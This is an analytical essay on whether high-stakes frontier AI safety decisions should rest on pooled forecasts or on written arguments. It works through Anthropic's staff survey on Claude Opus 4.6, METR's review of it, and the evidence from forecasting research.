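# Aggregated numbers or stated reasons as the basis for high-stakes AI safety decisions

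## The decisions, and what counts as a number or a reason

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, worry that a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into critical computer systems, or that it could act against its developers' wishes. Before they deploy a new model, they have to judge how dangerous it is, and no test measures this directly.

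That judgement can be based on an aggregate, which is one number computed from many people's estimates, such as the median answer in a survey of specialists. It can also be based on a written argument, which a reader can check and challenge step by step. Some people would base the decision on the aggregate, because pooled forecasts tend to be more accurate than a typical individual's. Others want reasons, because a median comes with no reasoning that they could question. Still others would collect both.

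The choice between numbers and reasons matters a good deal. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that the risks to public safety could stem largely from a small number of "go/no-go" decisions inside a few companies.

### Two kinds of decision

A company has to decide whether to release a model to the public and, before that, whether its own staff may use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own safeguards. Internal use can itself be risky, since staff may hand a model a large share of the company's research before any customer sees the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company's regular public Risk Reports to cover any internal model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research.

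Besides a plain yes or no, a company can limit who gets access, add monitoring, or hold the model back until its security improves.

The other kind of decision is whether the model has reached a level of ability at which the company promised stronger safeguards or a halt. Anthropic made such promises in 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the company's first policy paired levels of capability with required safeguards, and committed it to pause if it could not put them in place in time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

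For example, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this view the night before, based on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. It then paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. By 1 September it had more evidence, and in *Path to Astra* it concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

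"Cannot rule out" and "meets" are different findings, and the weaker one was enough to stop some of the work. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal obligations, OpenAI describes this as a habit: it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not exclude the possibility, even with no direct evidence. This matters for anyone who wants to use an aggregate. Suppose a panel puts the chance that a model has crossed a threshold at 15%. If the standard is "more likely than not", the model is under. If the standard is "cannot rule out", it is over. The number is the same in both cases, so somebody has to fix the standard before the number can decide anything. (The thresholds themselves may move as well. In August 2026 Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was redrafting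 its framework.)

Whether a model has crossed a threshold is also a separate question from how dangerous it is. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's account of the risks from automated AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning should come while the risk is still low.

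Findings about the same threshold can even differ in subject. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two Anthropic documents from November 2026. In a securities filing of 10 November, the company declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. In the technical report for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, it judged that this model had not met the threshold, and called the assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. An accurate forecast about one may therefore be no help with a decision that depends on the other.

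### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold describes something a model can do. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

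Some capability thresholds are much harder to test. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is crossed if its models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double its former rate for reasons that are plausibly largely due to automation. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective computing scale by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81. To apply the second condition, staff have to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

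A risk threshold limits the probability of a stated harm. The standard example comes from aviation, where the US regulator limits failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one catastrophic event in 114,155 aircraft-years. An AI threshold might cap how much a model's help increases the probability that criminals cause a given amount of damage.

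Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because the public cares about harm and capability is only a proxy for it. A dangerous ability does little damage if nobody willing to misuse it can get access to the model. But risk is hard to measure. AI has a short record of incidents, so risk estimates draw heavily on modelling and expert judgement. They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Murray and colleagues observe that the companies' frameworks contain only capability thresholds.

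Both risk thresholds and capability thresholds can be applied using either numbers or reasons. A company can poll its staff on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and take the majority view, or it can defend a risk estimate at length in prose. OpenAI runs tests with cutoff scores fixed in advance, but a low score can help rule out a capability more readily than a high score can establish it. The company describes its final finding as a "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence.

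Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts to take part in the study reported in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, and 166 did so in the autumn of 2024. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (an average of 1.56). They also wanted thresholds to come with a justification (1.42) and firmly rejected the idea that AI companies alone should set them (−1.43). They agreed less strongly that thresholds should be numerical (0.62), and about a third took no side on that.

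Respondents agreed that risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions (1.22), and agreed just as strongly that reliable methods for estimating the risks are lacking (1.23). The average was 0.00 for a strict rule barring companies from deploying a system that exceeds a risk threshold. Widespread hesitation looks likelier than a split into two opposed camps, because this statement was not among the five that divided respondents most. The survey is two years old, and its organisers acknowledge that the questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

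### Where aggregates come from, and how to score them

Most of the aggregated numbers in this debate come from prediction markets, expert surveys and superforecaster panels. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens. For example, if a contract pays $1, a price of 12 cents suggests a probability of roughly 12%. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can bet against it. In an expert survey, the organiser combines estimates from specialists, who usually get no reward for being right. A superforecaster panel consists of people who have been highly accurate in forecasting tournaments, though they may know little about AI when they start.

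A market produces its own price. With a survey or a panel somebody has to choose a formula. The median is the middle answer. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. The geometric mean of odds takes a little more work. First turn each probability *p* into odds:

*o* = *p* / (1 − *p*)

Then multiply the *n* odds together, take the *n*th root, and turn the result back into a probability:

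*O* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*), pooled probability = *O* / (1 + *O*)

Suppose five people put the chance of some harm at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The median is 5%, the mean is 13.6%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 6.1%. If the company has promised to stop at 10%, it stops under the mean and carries on under the other two. The median would not change if the most worried person raised their estimate from 50% to 99%. With the geometric mean of odds, a single answer of 0% makes the pooled figure zero, whatever the other four people think.

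Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 10% of the events she gives a 10% chance will happen. Calibration is less demanding than it sounds, so people also use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better.

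Anna and Ben each forecast ten events, two of which happen. Anna gives every event a 20% chance. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't show which two events to worry about. Her score is (2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²) / 10 = 0.16. Ben gives 70% to the two events that happen and 10% to the other eight. His calibration is worse on this small set, but his score is better, at (2 × 0.3² + 8 × 0.1²) / 10 = 0.026.

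Both measures require events with known outcomes, preferably many. They are almost useless for distinguishing a forecaster who puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a thousand from one who puts it at one in a million. Both forecasters score almost zero in a year without a catastrophe, yet a regulator might allow the smaller risk and forbid the larger.

### From a bare number to an argument

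A number can come with more or fewer reasons. Suppose a company asks thirty security specialists how likely a new model is to contribute to a billion-dollar cyberattack within a year.

At one end, the decision-maker receives only a bare number, such as "median 4%". She can compare it with a limit, but she cannot tell whether the specialists had the same attack in mind or whether they assumed the company's safeguards would work.

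If each specialist also attaches a rationale, meaning the written reasons for the estimate, the median may still be 4%. But the decision-maker might notice that everyone above 15% mentions theft of the model itself and nobody below 2% does. She could take that back to the group, roughly as the Delphi method does in formal rounds of anonymous estimates and feedback.

A structured argument also lays out how the conclusion follows from the evidence, and it can contain many numbers. Murray and colleagues break the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. In an invented example, 200 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success does $2 million of damage, so the expected damage is $40 million a year. If a model raises the success rate to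 3%, the expected damage rises to $120 million. A critic who thinks 3% is too low can point to that step and recalculate the total. In the actual method, experts supply a range for each quantity and a simulation carries their uncertainty through to the total, so the argument contains aggregates, each attached to a particular step.

A structured argument can also do without probabilities. A company might argue that any model able to mount such an attack could also pass certain tests, and that this model failed them even though skilled people tried hard to get it to pass. Engineers in other industries call a full argument of this type, with its evidence, a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes safety cases as a goal and expresses doubt that the company can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

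### What the decision rests on, and what goes on record

The dispute between numbers and reasons is therefore about what the decision should rest on and what must be on record when somebody makes it. These two questions can have different answers. A board could follow a forecasting panel's median exactly and still require every panellist to file a rationale. Or it could decide after a long argument in a meeting and record only the vote.

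The companies' current rules are more detailed about what to record. OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. Anthropic commits to setting out in its Risk Reports the threats it considered, the evidence, the safeguards and its reasons for thinking the benefits justify the risks. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate. Neither company commits to using a pooled probability.

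An aggregated number decides the outcome if the decision-maker has agreed in advance to act on it, for example by ruling out release when the number is above 5%. If she may go against it, the number is one input among others. Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to "inform" decisions without determining them, at least until the estimates become more reliable. They also suggest ways to give an estimate some force without letting it block a release. For example, a company whose estimate crosses the limit could be required to notify its board or a regulator, or to run another round of in-depth tests.

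The strict rule still has an advantage. A company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to decide, after seeing the estimate, that the risk is acceptable, and a limit fixed beforehand makes this harder. Koessler and colleagues agree, but add that the company then has an incentive to lower the estimate itself. If 5% blocks a release, the company has a motive to choose the assessors, the wording or the formula that yields 4%.

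In practice, an input can become the verdict. A company may describe a staff survey as one consideration among several, but if the other evidence is inconclusive, the decision will rest on the survey, and no one will have had to defend using it as a decision rule.

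## A threshold decision that rested on sixteen survey answers

In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. Under the company's policy at the time, a model crossed the threshold for automated AI research if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The model had to handle that researcher's long projects, not just most of the short tasks. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, mainly because of a survey of 16 members of its own technical staff.

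### Why the tests no longer helped

Anthropic had a set of automated tests for this question, most of which had a cutoff. A score below the cutoff counted as evidence that the model could not replace a researcher. Opus 4.6 beat most of the cutoffs, according to the results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the model.

In one test, Opus 4.6 had to speed up performance-critical code. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make this code run 300 times faster. Opus 4.6 made it run 427 times faster with an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work) and 190 times faster with the usual one. In another test, it sped up the training of a small language model 34-fold, against a cutoff of 4-fold. It scored 0.612 on a set of scaled-down research projects, just over the cutoff of 0.6. It missed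 the cutoff on a few tests. For example, the compiler it wrote for an unfamiliar programming language passed 66% of the harder checks, below the cutoff of 90%.

Because of these scores, Anthropic could no longer use the tests to show that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace a researcher, though the scores didn't prove that it could. The company also looked at how its staff used the model and found many real research tasks that the model had failed but an entry-level human would have found straightforward. Even so, Anthropic wrote that its determination rested "primarily" on the survey.

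If the 16 people were wrong, their mistake probably had little practical effect on this release. A model over the threshold needed a certain standard of security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case explaining how Anthropic had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic had decided to write such a report for Opus 4.6 anyway, so that its compliance would not depend on a difficult and subjective assessment.

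### Five people who first answered otherwise

Anthropic asked the 16 whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Eleven chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Three thought replacement was likely with such improvements, and two thought it was already possible.

On the first count, 5 of 16 people (31%) put the model at the threshold or within three months of it. Anthropic had not set a rule in advance for how many would be enough. It wrote only that it would expect a model over the threshold to get "many affirmative responses" across most or all of its internal domains. A majority rule would already have put the model under the threshold on this count, but five yeses from people who do this work professionally are hard to dismiss if the standard is "cannot rule out".

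Anthropic then contacted all five. Several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with a yes, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, each of the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or, on reflection, judged the model less capable. The company then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could fully automate the job with current or near-future scaffolding.

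The follow-up did some good. Anthropic asked respondents to explain their answers and found that they had been answering different questions, so a count of those answers meant little, and "5 of 16" would have misled readers too.

The respondents' comments were also more informative than the count. They wrote that Opus 4.6 lacked "taste", had trouble revising its plans after learning something new, and lost track of context in large codebases, but that with some guidance it sometimes finished a week of junior-level work in less than a day. Someone assessing the next model could check whether each of these weaknesses remained.

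Staff estimates of how much the model increased their own productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, or from 1.3 to 8 times their output without it, with a median of 100%. Part of the spread may come from whom Anthropic asked. Its earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, while this one deliberately included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles. Anthropic acknowledged that people who use a model less are also less able to judge it.

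Anthropic openly called the case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and placed Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone". It thought it highly probable that near-future models could cross the threshold, and said it expected such assessments to become "substantially more ambiguous".

### What was wrong with the number

The survey soon had to support a larger claim. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, the company argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low", because the model was not capable enough. METR, the independent evaluator, examined this argument in the spring and published its findings in May. Anthropic gave it the survey questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations and other unpublished material. (Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, but it did not, and it redacted nothing.)

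METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) grades its objections as minor, significant or critical. Minor issues were very unlikely to change the risk report's key conclusion, while significant issues introduced real uncertainty about some claim. METR found no critical issues, which would probably have affected the key conclusion.

The most damaging objection, in my reading of the arithmetic, would be the coarse answers, which METR graded as significant.

 

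Someone who puts the chance of replacement at 1% ticks "Unlikely", and so does someone who puts it at 45%. If all 16 had believed 45%, Anthropic could have reported the same result, that nobody thought the model met the threshold. The count shows only how many people put the chance above 50%, and a claim of "very low" risk needs a much smaller figure. METR suggested adding an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people write in any percentage.

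METR also doubted that the staff were calibrated, and graded this as significant too. Its randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of what people report in surveys about AI and their own work. It was especially sceptical of respondents' judgements about how much a model they had not used for long could improve with better scaffolding. More precise answer options would not fix this, because a precise answer can still be wrong.

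METR considered the small sample a minor issue. If one in six of Anthropic's technical staff thought the model met the threshold, a random draw of 16 people would still miss all of them about one time in twenty, because (5/6)¹⁶ is roughly 0.05. So even a genuine zero out of 16 is compatible with a fair amount of dissent in the company.

METR also thought the survey's wording might have nudged people towards reassuring answers. Staff saw the safety level at stake in the title and read in the opening line that the survey was "one of our main inputs" on whether to rule it out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR graded the issue as minor and considered it reasonable to tell people the survey's purpose, but recommended more neutral phrasing.

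The last objection to the number is that Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied higher risk. METR pointed out that an employee may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. From the summaries it saw, METR had no reason to think the pressure had been strong, and it rated the concern as minor.

Even without any pressure, following up only with the people who said yes can bias the count. Suppose three of the five yeses and two of the eleven noes were mistakes. Correcting only the yeses would leave two, when the true count is four. Nobody knows whether any of the eleven misread the question, because Anthropic did not ask them. Asking them would have taken eleven more conversations.

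### What was wrong with the argument

Two of METR's objections would stand even if Anthropic had surveyed a thousand people and recorded every answer to the nearest percent.

Anthropic's report covers automated research in any field where fast progress could be dangerous, but its evidence is about AI research, which the company called its "early proxy" for the other fields. That proxy works only if models can automate AI research before they can automate, say, weapons research. METR thought this was probably true but wanted an explicit argument, such as a comparison of models against human experts in several fields.

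The other gap is between full automation and acceleration. Research would not be fully automated if humans still chose its direction while AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results. But AI progress could still speed up enormously and bring the same dangers. METR graded both gaps as significant, and marked itself "uncertain" on whether the lack of full automation was enough to call the risk low.

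Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, which it quotes in the same report, cover models that "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. The survey addressed only full automation. Anthropic had a little evidence on acceleration from tracking the pace of improvement across its models. Its best estimate was that progress had been relatively steady for about a year, but it described this work as early-stage and had low confidence in the result.

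These gaps are easier to find than the faults in the survey. Any reader of the published argument could notice that it skipped a step, but METR had to see the questionnaire to learn that its lowest answer was "<50%".

### How the answers became "none"

In the Risk Report, Anthropic summarized the survey by saying that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." The entry does not mention that five participants first answered otherwise, or that there was a follow-up. Readers had to go to the System Card to learn about either.

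The sentence was also inaccurate. Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different". That may well be right, but the report presented Anthropic's interpretation as the respondent's own view. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one, and graded this as significant. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50%, some of them only after a follow-up, and one did not directly answer.

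METR also found a smaller error. The questionnaire had asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, but the report left out the word "modest". Staff who doubted that modest improvements would be enough therefore appeared to doubt that larger ones would be, too.

METR expected Anthropic to correct both points, so it published two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed the corrections. The corrections make the report more accurate, but the survey is still no stronger as evidence.

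The summary of Anthropic's Risk Report also left out some of the company's own doubt, so someone who read only the summary would have come away more reassured than someone who read the details. In the System Card, Anthropic had put the model in a gray zone, while in the summary it described the model as "far from" able to fully automate research. These statements are about different things, since a model could be close to replacing a junior researcher and still be far from replacing everyone. But in the body of the report, Anthropic wrote more cautiously that the model was "not at (or very close to)" full automation, and that this was harder to rule out than before.

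### Why METR still agreed

METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, because it had other evidence. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 indicated that the model could not carry out research in the key fields by itself. The public had also been using the model for months, with no credible reports of it automating a substantial part of any dangerous field. Anthropic had privately supplied further supporting evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, but METR did not think this would have been enough without the outside evidence.

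METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the original report. It would have asked for much more information and might have upgraded some of its objections to critical if the answers were unsatisfactory.

Anthropic had to decide in February, without the months of uneventful public use that provided good evidence by May. The conclusion seems to have been correct, but the survey was a poor basis for it. A company that learns only that its survey led to the right answer may trust the next one too much, when its models are closer to the threshold.

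### From "less than a factor of 2" to "met"

By August 2026, the question for Anthropic had changed to whether AI progress was running at double its former rate. This change closes the gap METR had found between full automation and acceleration. Zinner explains that progress must also be double the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI, and that the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

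Anthropic judged in its August Risk Report that it had not met the threshold, but added that "we are less confident in this assessment", as SiliconANGLE reported. The public version put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in a private version.

The public phrase "less than a factor of 2" is true of both 1.2 and 1.97. In the earlier example, where doubling a year's progress means 81-fold growth in effective computing scale instead of 9-fold, a factor of 1.2 gives about 14-fold growth and a factor of 1.97 about 76-fold. METR thought that the public report understated the acceleration. Anthropic had made a mixed set of answers look unanimous in February, and in August it replaced a figure just below the limit with a phrase that did not show how close it was.

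Still, the figure could not have settled the matter, because nobody can measure a speedup like this finely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, and even a clear 2.1 would not show how much of it was due to AI. Anthropic was fairly confident that other factors explained the speedup in 2025, but believed that its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend since then. An outsider needs the reasoning behind these claims about causes to judge whether the threshold was met.

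METR drew on the private report and extensive non-public data to conclude in November that the mid-July models had plausibly crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR added that most of the relevant researchers, both its own and Anthropic's, leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. This is another head count, and it omits how many researchers leaned the other way and how strongly.

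At least one person at METR took a firmer view in the autumn. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. Cotra had read Anthropic's policy and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

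Zinner traces how Anthropic's position changed within about two weeks through three versions of a securities filing. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it declared that it had met the threshold, based on expected progress.

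The policy allows this, since the threshold applies if Anthropic will "observe or expect" a doubling. The rule makes sense because faster progress shows up in test results only after the research that produced it is over, so a company that waits for the results will respond late.

Anthropic based this decision on a forecast but published very little of it. The filing does not name the future models or say how large a speedup Anthropic expects, or by when. It also gives outsiders no probability to score later and no argument to examine. In February, they at least had the 11–3–2 split and the respondents' comments. Anthropic says it is still assessing the data and will publish further reports.

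## The case for letting aggregated numbers decide

In the strongest version of what advocates of aggregation propose, many people with good forecasting records each give a probability for a precisely worded event. A formula fixed beforehand combines these probabilities, and the decision depends on whether the result crosses a limit also fixed beforehand, so nobody has to win an argument at the time. Every forecaster gets a score once the outcome is known. Anthropic's staff survey is a poor example of this approach. Sixteen insiders chose between a few coarse answers, nobody could score them afterwards, and the company had no rule for turning the answers into a decision.

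### Why averaging works

Suppose three forecasters give an event probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, which average 0.31, while the squared error of their mean forecast, 0.5, is 0.25. The difference of 0.06 is exactly the variance of the three forecasts, (0.09 + 0 + 0.09) / 3.

The same relation holds for any set of forecasts *x*ᵢ with mean *m*, and any outcome *y*:

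(*m* − *y*)² = average of (*x*ᵢ − *y*)² − average of (*x*ᵢ − *m*)²

The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the estimates. Each person's error is (*x*ᵢ − *m*) + (*m* − *y*), where *x*ᵢ is their estimate, *m* is the mean estimate and *y* is the true value. Squaring these errors and averaging them gives the variance plus the crowd's squared error, because deviations from a mean sum to zero and the cross term disappears.

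Because the variance of the forecasts is never negative, the squared error of their mean is never higher than the forecasters' average squared error, and it is lower whenever they disagree. This holds regardless of the forecasters' skill. When advisers disagree, a decision-maker should therefore expect a lower squared error from averaging their forecasts than from trusting one adviser picked at random.

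The guarantee is weaker than it may sound. The forecaster who said 0.8 was much more accurate than the average, and anyone who could have identified her in advance should have listened to her alone. Averaging also doesn't correct errors that everyone shares. If all three had said 0.2, the variance would be zero and the mean would be as wrong as each of them. This is a real worry with frontier AI, where specialists tend to read the same few test results. Advocates of aggregation respond that forecasters should be chosen because they have good records and differ from one another, and there is good evidence on how much this helps.

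### The tournament of 2011 to 2015

IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, paid five university teams to compete at forecasting world events over four years. The questions covered topics such as oil prices, clashes in the East China Sea and the next president of Russia. Each team could recruit, train and combine forecasters as it liked, and the team with the lowest Brier score won. The Good Judgment Project, led from the University of Pennsylvania, won every year. Its volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 events, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019).

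The project also ran experiments inside the tournament, which Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. It assigned volunteers at random to work alone, to work alone while seeing other people's forecasts, to join a team or to trade in a market. Some of them got about 45 minutes of training in probability. After the first year it put the 60 best performers into five elite teams, and these were the original superforecasters. If they had merely been lucky, their scores should have slipped back in the second year, but they did not. In the last week before a question closed, superforecasters averaged 0.07, against 0.26 for untrained people working alone. (The tournament added up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so its scores on yes-or-no questions are double those on the scale used earlier.)

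*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project's best method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts. It beat the simple average of untrained volunteers working alone by 60%, and the other university teams by 40%. Better recruits, training, and teams or markets each improved results by roughly 10%. The largest single gain, 35% over a plain average, came from the formula for combining the forecasts.

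That formula gave more weight to stronger forecasters, discounted old forecasts, and then pushed the average away from 50%. Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012), in *The Good Judgment Project*, found the push the most valuable of the three. Suppose half the group knows nothing about an event and sensibly says 50%, while the other half is well informed and says 90%. The average is 70%, which is too low, because the ignorant half has no evidence against the 90%. The remedy is to raise the odds to a power *a*:

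new odds = (*m* / (1 − *m*))^*a*

Ungar and colleagues used values of *a* between 3 and 4. An average of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. If *a* is 3, cubing these odds gives 12.7, which is a probability of 93%.

The same step could be dangerous for small risks. An average of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and cubing those odds gives 1 to 6,859, or about 0.015%. If thirty specialists all say 5% because they have read the same report, nothing justifies such a drop. Ungar and colleagues accept that when everyone agrees, it may be best not to make the average more extreme at all. They could tune their formula on political questions with known outcomes, but nobody has a set of past AI catastrophes to tune it on. A safety regulator would do better with the median, which came a close second in their tests.

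*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* compares markets with polls in the same tournament. More than 2,400 people forecast 261 events and were randomly assigned either to trade in a market or to state probabilities. Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the polls. But polls of teams were more accurate than the markets after a formula weighted people by past accuracy, discounted old forecasts and recalibrated the result. Their lead was largest at the start of long-running questions, often when a regulator most needs an answer.

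Prices also left out some of what the traders knew. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) found that combining prices with people's stated beliefs gave better forecasts than prices alone. A company can therefore get a good aggregate without running a market. However, the winning teams had also exchanged reasons, so the result only partly supports relying on numbers alone.

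Markets do well outside experiments too. *The knowability of the future* covers about a million resolved contracts on four platforms and finds their prices highly calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), which reports on a journal article of the same scope, adds that there were systematic over- or underestimates in some highly consequential areas. Good calibration across sport, elections and share prices is therefore only modest evidence that markets would be well calibrated on AI safety.

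### How good AI forecasters have become

According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. AI systems can answer the same question cheaply, and answer it again whenever something changes. If their forecasts are accurate, the objection that aggregates arrive too late for a release decision is much weaker.

The main test of whether AI systems can forecast as well as superforecasters is ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Half of its questions concern data series, such as share prices, and half come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. In FRI's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, superforecasters led the best AI systems by 0.017 Brier points, and FRI projected that the gap would close in November 2026. In July, ahead of that date, FRI's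 *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for differences in question difficulty.

This result may not carry over to AI risk, because ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price of each market question, and a question about an unreleased model's dangers will usually have no price to copy. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked how many of 527 entries improved on the price they had seen. 442 did significantly worse, and none demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The benchmark's own baseline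 models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, on an index where always answering 50% earns 50. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasts, points to one model whose forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

A second comparison, on the forecasting site Metaculus, had a similar result for overall skill. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to be significant. The margin was about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. A team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by 12 points, so the choice of which systems to average still matters.

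On ordinary questions, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. Questions about AI are harder for both, and both have tended to underestimate AI progress.

### Why a scored number is hard to fudge

In 1961, the US joint chiefs of staff thought the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success. In their report to President Kennedy, they called this "a fair chance". The report's author later said he had meant "not too good", but Kennedy allegedly took it as something better. The invasion was a disaster. In their 2019 overview, Mellers and colleagues say they think a number might have prevented the blunder.

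Vague words also protect the person who uses them. An adviser who writes that something "might happen" can claim to have been right either way, because readers may take the phrase to mean anything from 10% to 90%. Tetlock and colleagues describe how a forecaster in trouble can also say that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually. A probability with a date attached rules out these defences.

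People can shade numbers too, so the advocate needs a way to make shading costly. A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster expects her best score when she reports exactly what she believes. The Brier score has this property. If she believes the probability is *p* and reports *q*, her expected score is:

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Her report affects only the first term, which is smallest when *q* = *p*. If she believes 30% but reports 5% to please her employer, her expected penalty rises from 0.21 to about 0.27. Some natural-looking rules reward misreporting. If the penalty were the distance between her report and the outcome, rather than the square of that distance, she would do best by reporting 0%.

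At very low probabilities, the Brier score does almost nothing to discourage misreporting. A forecaster who believes 1% and reports 0.1% raises her expected penalty by less than 1%. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is −ln(*r*), where *r* is the probability she gave to whatever actually happened, and the same misreport raises the expected penalty by about 25%. Anyone who scores forecasts of rare disasters should therefore use the logarithmic rule. The main findings on training and teams that Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 hold under both rules.

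Forecasters may have stronger motives than getting a good score. An employee with valuable shares in the company may be willing to accept a bad score on the one question that decides a release. The obvious solution is to recruit forecasters who have no stake in the answer and who want to protect a record built over hundreds of other questions.

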